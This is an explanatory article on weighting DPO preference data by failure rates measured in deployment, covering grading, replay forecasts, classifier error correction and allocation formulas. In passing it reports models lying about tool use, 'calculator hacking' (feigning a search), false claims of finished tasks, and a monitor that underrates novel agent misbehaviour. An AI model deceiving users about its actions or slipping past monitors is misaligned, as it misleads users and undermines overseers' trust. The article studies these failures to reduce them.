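# Using failure data from deployment to weight the preference data for direct preference optimization

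## What DPO learns from, and where deployment data enters

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a label showing which response is better. Developers usually run it late in training, after the model has learned to follow instructions, to adjust its style, its safety behaviour and sometimes its reasoning. Once a model is in public use, its developer can measure how often it goes wrong and on which subjects, and use those measurements to choose the subjects of the next round of pairs. It is an open question whether this makes a model safer without making it refuse more harmless requests or lose general ability.

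Suppose a company runs a general-purpose assistant and grades a random sample of 200,000 conversations. Of these, 2,000 (1%) concern symptoms that may need urgent care. The graders mark 160 of those answers as failures, mostly because the assistant advised an appointment in a day or two when it should have told the user to go to hospital at once. They mark 1,980 failures in the other 198,000 conversations, so the failure rate is 8% for urgent symptoms and 1% for everything else. The company now needs 100,000 preference pairs to train the next version. If it allocates them in proportion to traffic, 1,000 will concern urgent symptoms. Allocating them in proportion to failures raises that number to about 7,500 and leaves 6,500 fewer pairs for everything else.

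The figures are invented, but *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* describes a similar failure in OpenAI's consumer health product. The researchers tested the system on 60 clinician-written cases under 16 conditions each, for a total of 960 responses. It handled classic emergencies such as stroke and anaphylaxis correctly, but it under-triaged 52% of the emergencies and sent patients with diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous complication of diabetes) for evaluation within 24 to 48 hours. A test like this can find a narrow failure, but only deployment traffic shows how often users encounter it. OpenAI monitors that traffic, and its *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the share of health responses with at least one flagged factuality issue fell by 71% in two months. The company credits better models and physicians' reviews, so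 outsiders can't attribute the drop to a particular mix of training data.

### The pair, the reference model and the loss

A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$. *Direct preference optimization*, OpenAI's guide for customers who fine-tune its models, gives an example in which a user asks how cold San Francisco is today. The chosen response gives the forecast with temperatures, and the rejected one says only that it is not particularly cold. The rejected response's only fault is that it is less useful than the chosen one, and a pair records only that comparison. For the assistant with the medical problem, a user might describe a diabetic brother who is vomiting, drowsy and breathing fast. The chosen response would send him to the emergency department, and the rejected one would suggest a clinic visit tomorrow.

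DPO also needs a reference model, written $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is a frozen copy of the model against which training measures change. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the paper that introduced the method, take it from the end of supervised fine-tuning, the earlier stage in which the model imitates good answers. The model in training, $\pi_\theta$, starts out identical to it; $\theta$ stands for the parameters that training adjusts. Training works with the log-ratio of the two models on a response $y$, written $\rho(y)$ here:

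$$\rho(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x).$$

The loss on one pair is then

$$\ell = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho(y_w) - \rho(y_l)]\big).$$

Here $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability a model assigns to the whole response $y$ after the prompt $x$, and the logarithms are natural. The log-ratio is positive if training has made a response more likely than it was under the reference model, and negative if less likely. The logistic function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The positive number $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the reference model.

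The formula comes from an older two-stage method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers first fit a reward model that scores responses, then train the language model to raise its score, with a penalty of strength $\beta$ for drifting from the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the known solution to the second stage, which is the reference model with each response's probability multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$, where $r$ is the reward, and then normalised. Solving for $r$ gives $\beta$ times the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. This term cancels under the Bradley–Terry model, a standard account of paired choices, because the probability of preferring one response depends only on the difference between the two rewards. The result is the loss above, which developers can use without fitting a separate reward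 model.

Suppose the reference model gives the good answer about the diabetic brother a log-probability of −42 and the bad answer −40, so it is about seven times as likely to produce the bad one. Before the first update, both log-ratios are zero and the loss is $-\log 0.5 = 0.693$. After some updates, the trained model gives the good answer −40 and the bad one −43. The log-ratios are now +2 and −3, a difference of 5. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss is $-\log\sigma(0.5) = 0.474$. With $\beta = 0.5$, the same shift would reduce the loss to 0.079, leaving little to gain by moving further. This is why a high $\beta$ keeps a model near its previous behaviour.

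DPO already weights preference pairs. Rafailov and colleagues show that each pair's gradient, its pull on the parameters, is multiplied by the logistic function of $-\beta$ times the bracketed difference. In the example, with $\beta = 0.1$, this factor starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.38 as the model learns the pair. *Pre-DPO* (2025) calls the reference model a "data weight adjuster" for this reason. DPO cannot find a model's weak spots unaided at the start of training, because the trained and reference models are identical and the factor is 0.5 for every pair, however well the model already answers that sort of question. How much a subject counts in those first updates depends largely on how many pairs about it are in the data.

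The full training loss is just the average of $\ell$ over whatever pairs the developer sampled. With the pairs sorted into domains (groups of prompts or behaviours, such as urgent symptoms), the average becomes

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_k w_k L_k,$$

where $L_k$ is the mean loss in domain $k$ and $w_k$ is its sampling weight, the share of training pairs that come from it. If the mean loss on urgent symptoms falls from 0.693 to 0.474, the overall loss falls by 0.002 when that domain has 1% of the pairs and by 0.016 when it has 7.5%. The DPO formula leaves the weights open, so somebody has to choose them, if only by accepting whatever mixture the available datasets happen to contain.

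Some teams choose their mix of preference data carefully. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of openly documented language models, lists the sources of a DPO set of 200,000 prompts. About 6% are safety prompts, about 10% are mathematics and about 12% are coding, while a fifth come from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. The team tried several mixtures and kept the one that performed best. It also tuned the number of pairs, since stopping early turned out to matter. Besides benchmark results like these, teams can use data from deployment to choose the mixture.

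Preference data that matches the proportions of deployment traffic will contain too few pairs on rare and serious subjects. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages contain indicators of suicidal ideation or intent, and that 0.01% indicate possible psychosis or mania. In those proportions, a set of 100,000 pairs would include about 50 on suicidal ideation or intent and 10 on psychosis or mania.

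### From live traffic to the next model

The cycle begins with collecting logs and grading them. For *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI used about 1.3 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations from people who allow the company to use their data for improvement. They excluded Temporary Chats, business accounts and conversations with attached files, so their rates apply most directly to the remaining traffic. Another language model graded only the last response in each conversation, using a fixed instruction for each of 20 categories, from sexual content to deceiving the user about tool use.

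Grading yields a failure rate, which is the share of responses in a defined set of conversations that a fixed grading procedure marks as failures. The rate depends heavily on which conversations are in the set. The invented assistant fails in 8% of conversations about urgent symptoms, but the same 160 failures come to 80 per 100,000 conversations of every kind. Williams and colleagues report the second kind of rate, per 100,000 turns, which combines how often a subject comes up with how badly the model handles it. A developer who wants to know where the model is weak needs to measure the two separately. The rate depends just as much on the grading procedure, since a stricter grader raises it even when the model hasn't changed. Graders also make mistakes, and rare failures leave few cases to count, so every rate is an estimate.

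The developer sets the sampling weights based on the failure rates and a judgment of how much harm each failure does. Part of the mixture normally goes to general data, which is meant to preserve ordinary helpfulness and ability. Someone has to find or make the remaining pairs. A logged failure supplies a prompt and a rejected response, but a person or another model still has to write the better answer.

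After training, the developer tests the model on prompts that were not in the training set. The developer has to check for the original failure and also for over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. An assistant trained on 7,500 pairs about emergencies may start refusing to discuss an ordinary headache. The triage test gives some reason to check non-urgent cases as well as emergencies, because ChatGPT Health did badly on both. If the new model passes, the developer deploys it and repeats the measurement with the same graders, as Williams and colleagues do after each release they study. The developer then repeats the process with new failures from the new traffic.

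Meta's *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually full account of such a loop, covering 15 successive versions of the model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. After each deployment, the team filtered the logged conversations for privacy and safety, removed near-duplicate prompts, and sampled what was left to match either the original traffic or preset target levels. No character could supply more than 3% of the conversations. Annotators ranked or rewrote responses, and two of their questions stayed the same throughout: whether a response was a false refusal (Meta's term for over-refusal) and whether it was a stock phrase. Candidate models had to pass automated safety checks and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. The team then compared the new model with the old one on live users for a week, usually giving each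 10% of traffic.

Nie and colleagues applied DPO between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and describe it as "a small patch for urgent safety and style fixes". The pairs came from internal safety data, image-generation data and the preference data of Llama 3.1, the model they had started from. The Llama pairs served as general data to maintain performance on public benchmarks. The loop's main aim was user engagement, and they give no rule for converting a measured failure rate into a number of DPO pairs. Their account is therefore good evidence that a company can run the cycle at scale, but much weaker evidence about how to set the weights.

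### Three ways to give a domain more weight

The company could make urgent symptoms count for 7.5% of training in quite different ways. Suppose its existing pool of 100,000 pairs contains 500 on the subject, or 0.5%. It could collect 7,000 new pairs and drop as many from other domains. It could draw each of the existing 500 pairs 15 times. Or it could keep the pool unchanged and multiply the loss on those 500 pairs by 15 and the loss on the rest by 0.93.

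Only collecting new pairs adds information, because they can include symptoms, phrasings and mistakes that the old 500 lack. This improves coverage, which is how fully the training pairs represent the prompts and responses the model will meet or produce. Collection is also the expensive option, especially where physicians have to judge the answers. Repetition and loss multiplication cost little, but they give more weight to the same 500 comparisons, including any the annotators got wrong.

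*Upsample or Upweight?* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proves that repeating an example and multiplying its loss are equivalent when each update uses the whole dataset. Actual training uses small random batches, where multiplying the loss gives noisier gradients. In the medical example, about 73% of 64-pair batches drawn from the unchanged pool contain no urgent-symptom pair, and any that does appear has its loss multiplied by 15. If the company instead draws those pairs 15 times as often, fewer than 1% of batches lack one, and each pair has its normal weight.

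Li and colleagues checked this on machine translation, with plentiful Czech or French data and scarce Romanian. Drawing Romanian more often cut the variance of the gradient norms from 2.25 to 0.62 in the Czech pairing and made training converge faster. In the French pairing, where the oversampling was heavy, it also made the model overfit the Romanian examples. To counter this, they oversampled the scarce languages early in training and then returned to natural proportions. *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients* (An, Ying and Zhu, 2020) also found an advantage for drawing examples more often, in regression, classification and a reinforcement-learning task. None of these experiments used DPO, so the size of the effect in DPO is uncertain, but the argument about batches does not depend on the loss function. The overfitting may well carry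 over too, because a pair drawn 15 times gets the equivalent of 15 passes, whereas the *Olmo 3* team makes a single pass over its preference pairs.

One advantage of multiplying the loss is that the multiplier can change during training without a new dataset. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) does this by raising the weight of the groups with the highest accumulated loss. *Plug-and-Play Training Framework for Preference Optimization* (2024) comes closer to using measured failures. It has the model attempt each mathematics problem several times, counts the right and wrong answers, and converts the counts into a weight for that problem's pair. However, both signals come from the training data. A group can have a high DPO loss because its labels are inconsistent, and a problem the model often gets wrong may be one that no user ever asks.

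Evidence on whether weights based on deployment failures work better comes from mathematical analysis of DPO, controlled experiments on smaller models, and developers' accounts of their own products. Only the developers' accounts involve live users, and the developers usually changed other things at the same time as the choice of pairs.

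## How well failure rates from deployment can be measured

Suppose the graders in the medical example had missed half of the 160 bad answers about urgent symptoms. The company would have measured a failure rate of 4% there instead of 8%, and allocating pairs in proportion to failures would have given the subject about 3,900 pairs instead of 7,500. Retesting the new model with the same graders would not have exposed the mistake, because they would have kept missing the same kind of answer.

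### What each source of failure data misses

Developers get failure data from graded random samples, from classifiers that run on live traffic, and from users who complain or leave a rating. Only the random sample gives a rate directly, because every conversation has the same chance of selection, so the share of failures in the sample estimates the share in all traffic. But a random sample can miss rare failures. A sample of 100,000 conversations will probably contain no example of a failure that occurs once in a million conversations.

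A classifier can read all the traffic, so it can find rare failures, but only of the kinds its designers gave it categories for. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) describe the effect of a missing category. They compared the automated checks on their company's food and drink ordering agent with a full human review of generated test conversations. In one batch, the reviewers found nine recurring problems, of which the checks caught two. In another batch, of 100 conversations, the reviewers confirmed 23 defects and the checks caught none.

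In a set of 220 of these conversations, the scoring model noted a suspected bug 125 times, and 114 of those notes described a fault in the cart or in the step where the customer confirms the order. But the scoring form covered only intent, brand voice and personalisation, so the model recorded 113 of the 114 faults as problems of brand voice. The gate didn't depend on those scores anyway, only on crashes, missing responses and a few hard-coded checks. These are small samples from one company's product, so the percentages mean little for other products. But other developers could easily have the same problem, because they can't count a type of failure that their scoring form has no category for.

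Users notice problems that nobody listed in advance, but many never complain, and they can't report errors they don't recognise. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) compares models on conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, and cautions that these are not a representative slice of traffic. GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than its predecessor's, but its responses contained an error only 3% less often, because it made more claims in each response. The size of the improvement therefore depends on whether the developer counts claims or responses, even when the conversations and errors are the same.

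Many developers also keep collections of prompts on which earlier models did badly. These are useful for stress tests but not for estimating failure rates in deployment. GPT-5.5 gave an unsafe answer to 17.8% of the harassment prompts in OpenAI's collection. OpenAI estimated from a sample meant to represent ordinary traffic that about 0.056% of turns would break the harassment policy, a rate about 300 times lower.

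### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Williams and colleagues tested whether a representative sample of conversations can be used to forecast a model's failure rates before its release. They cut off each ChatGPT conversation after one of the user's messages and had the new model write the next response. They used the share of failures among these responses as the forecast and compared it with the live rate after release.

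The team's 1.3 million conversations came from four successive models: about 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and 700,000 from GPT-5.4. The GPT-5.4 forecasts, which cover 20 categories of failure, are the most trustworthy because the team fixed them before looking at the live results, though it revised them after the model's release. It made the forecasts for the earlier models in retrospect. The team also excluded employees' conversations and traffic from the programming interface (API) and the coding agent Codex, so a company whose customers mostly use agents or build on the API would need to measure its own rates.

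The forecasts were usually close. Across 60 pairs of category and release, the correlation between forecast and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), OpenAI's announcement of the method, reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5 and the worst errors were roughly ten times larger. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure anything rarer than one message in 200,000.

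OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts" are the most relevant comparison for failure logs because they are real prompts that had already caused failures. Williams and colleagues compared how well these prompts and replayed representative traffic predicted whether a type of disallowed content would become more or less common. Where the actual rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replayed traffic gave the right direction in 12 of 13 cases (92%) and the challenging prompts in 7 (54%). Across all 27 cases, including those with smaller changes, replayed traffic was right in 20 and the challenging prompts in 16.

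Thirteen cases is a small sample, and nine of them come from the retrospective forecasts. Also, three of the prompts' six misses were ties on extremism, where the score showed no failures before or after. Even so, replay got five changes right that the prompts got wrong, and the reverse never happened.

The 54% figure is discouraging for anyone who logs only failures, since random guessing would give about 50%. The log contains prompts that an earlier model got wrong. Running a new model on them shows how many old failures have gone away, but the new model may also fail on prompts that the earlier model handled well, and those aren't in the log. Chance also exaggerates the improvement. Suppose a model fails on each of many prompts one time in ten, and each prompt is logged when it fails. Rerunning the same model on the logged prompts, with no further training, would show an improvement of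 about 90%.

A failure log can't give a failure rate on its own, because it leaves out the total number of conversations. Fifty logged failures about medicines could come from 500 conversations or from 50,000. The developer needs at least a count of all conversations in each domain, and preferably a random sample of them that includes the successes. Logged failures can still be good material for preference pairs, but the log can't show how many pairs a domain should have.

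Replay did less well against a much simpler forecast, that each failure will be as common as it was with the previous model. On Williams and colleagues' preregistered test, replay was no better overall (p = 0.66). It had the smaller error in 8 of the 11 categories where the GPT-5.4 rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 where the rate had changed less. The result looked somewhat better for replay until the team found that an old rate for fabricated facts had been entered as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. OpenAI's announcement emphasises the categories with the larger changes, which fairly describes where the method helps, but nobody knows before a release which categories those will be.

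The developer can set sampling weights using failure rates measured on the current model's live traffic, since most of those rates will still be roughly right for the next model. After the DPO run, the developer can use replay to check the new model before release and catch large changes that the old rates would miss. For example, the rate of lying about tools rose from 65 per 100,000 turns with GPT-5.2 to 206.8 with GPT-5.4, close to the 198.2 forecast from replay.

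Replay's forecasts can also be badly wrong. GPT-5.1 was the first model to show a habit the team calls "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search. The rate was 11.0 per 100,000 with GPT-5.2. Replay forecast that it would fall to 1.7 with GPT-5.4, but it rose to 35.2. A developer who had used the forecast to plan the next round of training would have reduced the weight given to this problem when its rate was about to triple.

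To find the source of such errors, the team replayed GPT-5.4's conversations using the same model. The prompts and model matched those in live use, so any remaining gap had to come from the replay environment. Most of the largest errors came from this source. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects these errors arose mainly because the sampling pipeline differed from the one in production, and has since addressed the problem.

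Failure rates also change while the model stays the same. Williams and colleagues found that the median variation within one deployment was greater than the median change from one deployment to the next, although the largest swings were greater between deployments than within them. Edits to the system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer gives the model) and other adjustments between releases may cause some of the variation within a deployment. A company that compares one week before retraining with one week after could therefore easily mistake an ordinary fluctuation for an effect of its new preference pairs.

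### Public conversations as a substitute

Researchers outside the big companies have no such logs, and a developer with a new product has few. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the replay with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, whose users had talked to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT traffic. They were right about which of two models was better 63.9% of the time, clearly but not far above chance.

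Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five OpenAI models and 19 categories. Within a category, the models' ranking by failure rate on WildChat resembled their ranking in deployment, with an average rank correlation of 0.57. GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking on the WildChat conversations at close to the rate seen in deployment, although those conversations took place years before the model existed. However, the range containing 95% of the forecasts extended to a factor of 11 in either direction, so a forecast of 1% could mean an actual rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 11%. Such forecasts can separate common failures from rare ones, but a developer who used them directly as weights could give a domain far too much or too little weight.

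The substitute works worst for agents. In the six categories that Sheahan and Carroll consider closest to agentic work, which include lying about tools and claiming to have finished a task, errors were about 37 times larger than in the rest. About two thirds of the WildChat conversations they used had no more than two user turns, and 3% contained only a greeting. The errors were larger because conversations like these can't elicit some of the failures that can occur when an agent edits files for an hour. Hiding the model's reasoning from the grader, as outsiders usually must, had a smaller effect. The average error for the misalignment categories rose from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, though the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

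OpenAI has tried to replay agents' work directly, using about 120,000 coding sessions by its own employees. This is difficult because an agent's next step depends on what its tools return, and developers don't want an unreleased model acting on live systems. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model imitate the tools' replies. They gave this simulator the original session, the code as it stood at the time and a database of past tool calls. A judge that had to pick the real session out of a pair then chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, up from 11.6% when the simulator had none of this information. OpenAI has kept using the method. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* describes a simulation over more than 54,000 internal coding tasks for that model. But these simulations use employees' coding tasks rather than customers' tasks, and no public dataset yet fills that gap.

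### When most flags are false

A grader can miss real failures or flag acceptable responses. Its sensitivity is the share of real failures that it flags, and its specificity is the share of acceptable responses that it does not flag. When failures are rare, most flagged responses can be false alarms even if specificity is very high.

If a failure occurs in 0.01% of conversations, a million conversations contain 100 real failures. A classifier with 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity would flag 90 of them. It would also flag 0.1% of the other 999,900 conversations, or about 1,000. Only about 8% of the 1,090 flags would be real, and the flag rate of 0.109% would be about eleven times the true failure rate. If the company built preference pairs from the flags without checking them, most of the "rejected" responses would not contain the failure.

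The standard correction works backwards from the flag rate. Write $\theta$ for the true failure rate, $q_1$ for sensitivity and $q_0$ for specificity. As *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out, the flag rate $p$ is the sum of the true and false alarms:

$$p = q_1\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta).$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, named after a paper of 1978:

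$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}.$$

In the example, the formula gives $(0.0010899 + 0.999 - 1)/0.899 = 0.0001$, which is the true rate of 0.01%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends the formula for model graders, with sensitivity and specificity estimated from a calibration set of responses that people have also labelled.

A small error in the estimated specificity can cause a large error in the corrected rate. Suppose the company believes the specificity is 99.9%. If it is really 99.89%, the corrected rate comes out at 0.021%, about twice the true rate. If it is really 99.91%, the corrected rate is below zero. To know a specificity of 99.9% to within a hundredth of a percentage point, the company would have to label roughly 380,000 acceptable responses by hand. With that much labeling, it could estimate the failure rate without the classifier.

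*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the denominator is small, which happens if the grader is little better than guessing. In the example above, the denominator is 0.899, well above zero, but the estimate is still fragile because false alarms outnumber real failures by eleven to one. The paper also considers an alternative called PPI++, which starts from the failure rate that people found in the calibration set and adjusts it by a fraction of the difference between the grader's flag rates in the full traffic and in that set. This ties the estimate to human labels, but a calibration set of ordinary size will contain hardly any failures this rare.

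A more practical remedy is to have people read the flagged conversations. The example has only 1,090 of them, and reading them reveals the 90 real failures without any estimate of specificity. Dividing 90 by the sensitivity of 0.9 gives the 100 failures that actually occurred. Sensitivity is still hard to estimate, because the ten missed failures are among almost a million unflagged conversations.

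When failure rates are used to set sampling weights, a single correction may not suit every domain. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of scientific peer review, applied the formula to 65,704 pairs of review comments. Its calibration data covered only some types of pair, so the researchers had to assume that the grader's error rates were the same on the others, which they call plausible but untested. A grader of chatbot conversations might well wrongly flag 0.1% of conversations about cooking and 1% of those about medicine. With a single correction for both, medicine would appear to have a higher failure rate than cooking even if the assistant did equally well on the two subjects. The calibration set therefore needs enough labelled examples from each domain that will get its own weight.

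No formula can recover the true failure rate from a grader that flags nothing. Zhang and colleagues point this out for the batch in which the ordering agent's gate caught none of the 23 defects. If sensitivity is zero and specificity is 100%, the numerator and denominator of the fraction are both zero.

### Small counts

Even with a perfect grader, chance affects the measured failure rate. Suppose the grader finds three failures in 100,000 conversations. The estimated rate is 3 per 100,000, but the usual 95% interval runs from about 0.6 to 8.8 per 100,000. A sample this size would contain three or more failures only about one time in 40 if the true rate were 0.6, and three or fewer about as rarely if it were 8.8. The upper end of the interval is about 14 times the lower end, and a weight proportional to the rate would be equally uncertain.

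Small counts also make comparisons between domains unreliable. If the grader finds three failures in one domain and six in a sample of the same size from another, the difference doesn't justify giving the second domain twice the weight, because two equally bad domains would produce a split at least that uneven about half of the time. Finding no failures is also weak evidence of safety. Sheahan and Carroll note that a failure has to occur at a rate of about 3 per 100,000 before a sample of 100,000 has a 95% chance of containing even one case.

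More data narrows the interval only slowly. To get it to about 20% on either side, a developer needs around 100 failures, which at 3 per 100,000 means grading more than three million conversations. The developer can instead smooth the estimates, so that a handful of cases can't change a weight too much, or, as Williams and colleagues suggest for very rare events, oversample risky conversations and then correct for the skew.

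Suppose a classifier flags 10,000 out of a million conversations. Reviewers find 50 failures in 1,000 of the flagged conversations and one failure in 1,000 of the other 990,000. Each failure in the first group stands for 10 conversations, and the one in the second group stands for 990. The estimated total is 1,490 failures, a rate of about 0.15%. Two thirds of that estimate comes from one conversation. If the reviewers had not drawn it, they would have reported 0.05%. Sampling flagged conversations more heavily gives a good estimate of the failures the classifier can detect, but the estimate for the rest is still very uncertain.

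### Counts that follow the reviewers

Human review can also give misleading failure counts when reviewers read more conversations from some domains than others, and more data does not fix this. For example, an assistant might fail in 1% of conversations about billing and 1% of those about travel, while reviewers read 9,000 conversations about billing and 1,000 about travel. They find 90 failures in billing and 10 in travel. If the company sets its weights by these counts, billing gets 90% of the preference pairs. If it also assigns the next round of reviews by the counts, the reviewers read the same number of conversations from each domain and find 90 and 10 failures again. Each round therefore appears to confirm the weights, and the imbalance lasts for as long as the two failure rates stay equal.

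The allocation also goes wrong when the failure rates differ. Each cycle multiplies the ratio of reviews between the two domains by the ratio of their failure rates. If travel really fails twice as often as billing, billing's share of the reviews falls from 90% to 82%, then 69%, 53% and 36%, and eventually to almost nothing, although billing still has half of travel's failure rate. Successful training would partly counteract this by lowering the failure rate in whichever domain gets the pairs. But it may take several releases before the domain that started with few reviews gets a large share of the pairs.

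Dividing each count by the number of conversations read corrects the first example, because 90 out of 9,000 and 10 out of 1,000 are both 1%. This works if reviewers choose conversations at random within each domain, but often a monitor chooses for them. OpenAI says that a model rates the severity of each of its internal coding agents' sessions from 0 to 4, and people mainly read those rated 3 or 4. To test how the monitor would rate a new kind of misbehaviour, the company removed known categories from its instructions one at a time. The monitor still rated 95% of the severity-3 cases at 2 or above, but it gave fewer than half of them a 3, so reviewers would not normally have read most of them. If nobody reads these cases, they won't get a category, and the next version of the monitor will underrate them too. OpenAI says it is developing further stages to bring unusual low-severity cases to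 people's attention.

A uniform audit sample avoids this feedback loop because its selection doesn't depend on earlier findings. If billing and travel have equal traffic, each will supply about half of the audited conversations, and the counts will be roughly equal in the first cycle. The audit can also find failures in subjects that had no category.

An audit is an inefficient way to study a small domain, however. In the earlier medical example, an audit of 10,000 conversations would include about 100 on urgent symptoms. Eight failures among those would suggest a rate of 8%, with an interval from 3.5% to 15%. It seems sensible to spend most of the reviewing effort where failures are likely and reserve a fixed part for the audit, even when reviewers keep finding few failures in it.

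### What users notice and graders miss

A user's complaint doesn't depend on the monitor's categories or the reviewers' queue, so it might reveal failures that both have missed. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) tested this in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*. They searched public collections of real conversations for remarks in which a user corrected or questioned the assistant, and had a model rewrite the criticised answer with and without the remark. In 1,000 such cases, Google's Gemini 3 Flash dealt with the complaint 89% of the time with the remark and 70% without it. The much smaller Qwen3-8B did so 53% of the time with the remark and 26% without it.

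They then took the cases in which only the rewrite made with the user's remark had fixed the problem, and asked a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which of the two rewrites was better. It should have chosen the fixed one every time, but did so in 34% of the cases from the larger model and 54% of those from the smaller one. Gemini seems to have favoured polish, as the rewrites made without the remark contained more changes of tone and formatting and fewer of substance.

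Don-Yehiya and colleagues suspect that a model has trouble detecting an error it could not have fixed unaided. They tested this with questions containing planted errors, such as a reversed condition in code, and had Gemini 3 Flash judge a smaller model's rewrites. It chose correctly 87.7% of the time on problems it could also solve alone, and 72.2% on problems where it had needed the user's help. If this holds more widely, a model grader that resembles the deployed model would undercount failures in the domains where that model is weakest, and those domains would then get too few preference pairs.

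The evidence for real conversations is weaker than the 34% suggests, because a model also decided whether each rewrite had fixed the problem, and on the real data its verdicts agreed only slightly with a human annotator's (a kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). On the planted errors, agreement was good (0.81), and the judge preferred the fixed answer in 54.6% of the larger model's cases and about 81% of the smaller model's. So graders do miss errors that a user has pointed out, but how often they do so in ordinary use is uncertain. The researchers expect the effect to carry over to training, but their experiment did not train any models.

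User feedback is also noisy. Another model judged that only 47.9% of the remarks would improve the answer for other people who asked the same question. For example, someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then mentions that it should be vegan has not found a failure. On the planted errors, a comment that explained the correction raised the share of fixed answers by 9 to 32 percentage points, depending on the model, while a comment that only stated the answer was wrong raised it by 3 to 10. A thumbs-down gives a developer about as much information as the second kind of comment, whatever its value as training data.

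Complaints may be most useful for testing the grader. If people have confirmed 200 complaints about bad dosage advice and the company's grader flags only 90 of those answers, its sensitivity for that kind of failure is about 45%, and the measured failure rate for the domain is probably much too low. The company can't calculate the rate itself from complaints, because nobody knows how many other users got bad advice and followed it.

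## Turning failure rates into sampling weights

Once a developer has usable failure rates, it still has to decide how many preference pairs each domain should get. The medical example allocated pairs in proportion to the number of failures, which is only reasonable if all failures are about equally bad. A developer that wants to reduce the damage its model does needs to start from the expected harm of an average conversation:

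$$H = \sum_k s_k f_k v_k.$$

Here $s_k$ is the traffic share of domain $k$, $f_k$ is its failure rate, and $v_k$ is the severity of a failure there, on a scale where a minor failure counts as 1. The table gives invented figures for an assistant with four domains.

| Domain | Traffic share | Failure rate | Severity | Failures per 100,000 conversations | Harm per 100,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
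| Everyday chat | 90% | 0.05% | 1 | 45 | 45 |
| Health | 6% | 0.5% | 5 | 30 | 150 |
| Self-harm | 0.5% | 2% | 20 | 10 | 200 |
| Tool use | 3.5% | 1% | 2 | 35 | 70 |

If the company sets its weights by failure rate alone, self-harm gets 56% of the pairs and everyday chat gets 1.4%. The failure rate is the chance that a given conversation in a domain goes wrong, so it doesn't depend on how many such conversations there are. With a failure rate of 2%, self-harm would still get 56% of the pairs if only one user a year raised the subject.

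Weighting domains by failure count gives everyday chat the largest share of the pairs, 37.5%, and self-harm the smallest, 8%, because a dull joke counts as much as a dangerous reply to someone in crisis. Weighting them in proportion to expected harm gives about 10% to chat, 32% to health, 43% to self-harm and 15% to tool use.

### How much an extra pair helps

Expected harm shows where the damage is now, but not how much of it more training would remove. To work that out, the company needs some assumption about how failures decline as pairs are added. A simple one is that the failure rate in a domain with $n_k$ pairs is

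$$f_k = c_k\, n_k^{-a},$$

where $c_k$ reflects how hard the domain is and $a$ is how quickly extra pairs help. With $a=1$, doubling the pairs halves the failure rate. This is an illustrative model. Nobody has established it as an empirical law for DPO.

The company has $N$ pairs in total and wants to minimise $\sum_k s_k v_k c_k n_k^{-a}$. One more pair in domain $k$ reduces the expected harm by about

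$$a\, s_k v_k c_k\, n_k^{-(1+a)}.$$

At the best allocation this quantity is the same in every domain. Otherwise the company could reduce harm by moving a pair from a domain where it does little to one where it does more. Setting the quantities equal and solving for $n_k$ gives

$$n_k \propto (s_k v_k c_k)^{1/(1+a)}.$$

With $a=1$ the exponent is one half, so the company should allocate pairs in proportion to the square root of $s_k v_k c_k$. A domain where this product is four times as large gets only twice the pairs, because the first pairs in any domain help the most. If the company uses the measured failure rates for $c_k$, the weights in the example are about 16% for chat, 30% for health, 34% for self-harm and 20% for tool use.

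*Representation Matters* (Rolf, Worledge et al., 2021) derives the same rule for classifiers, without the severity term. Its error model also includes a term that falls with the total amount of data and a term that more data can't reduce, but neither affects the best split. Under this rule, when all groups are equally hard, a small group should get more than its population share of the data, even if the only aim is to do well on average.

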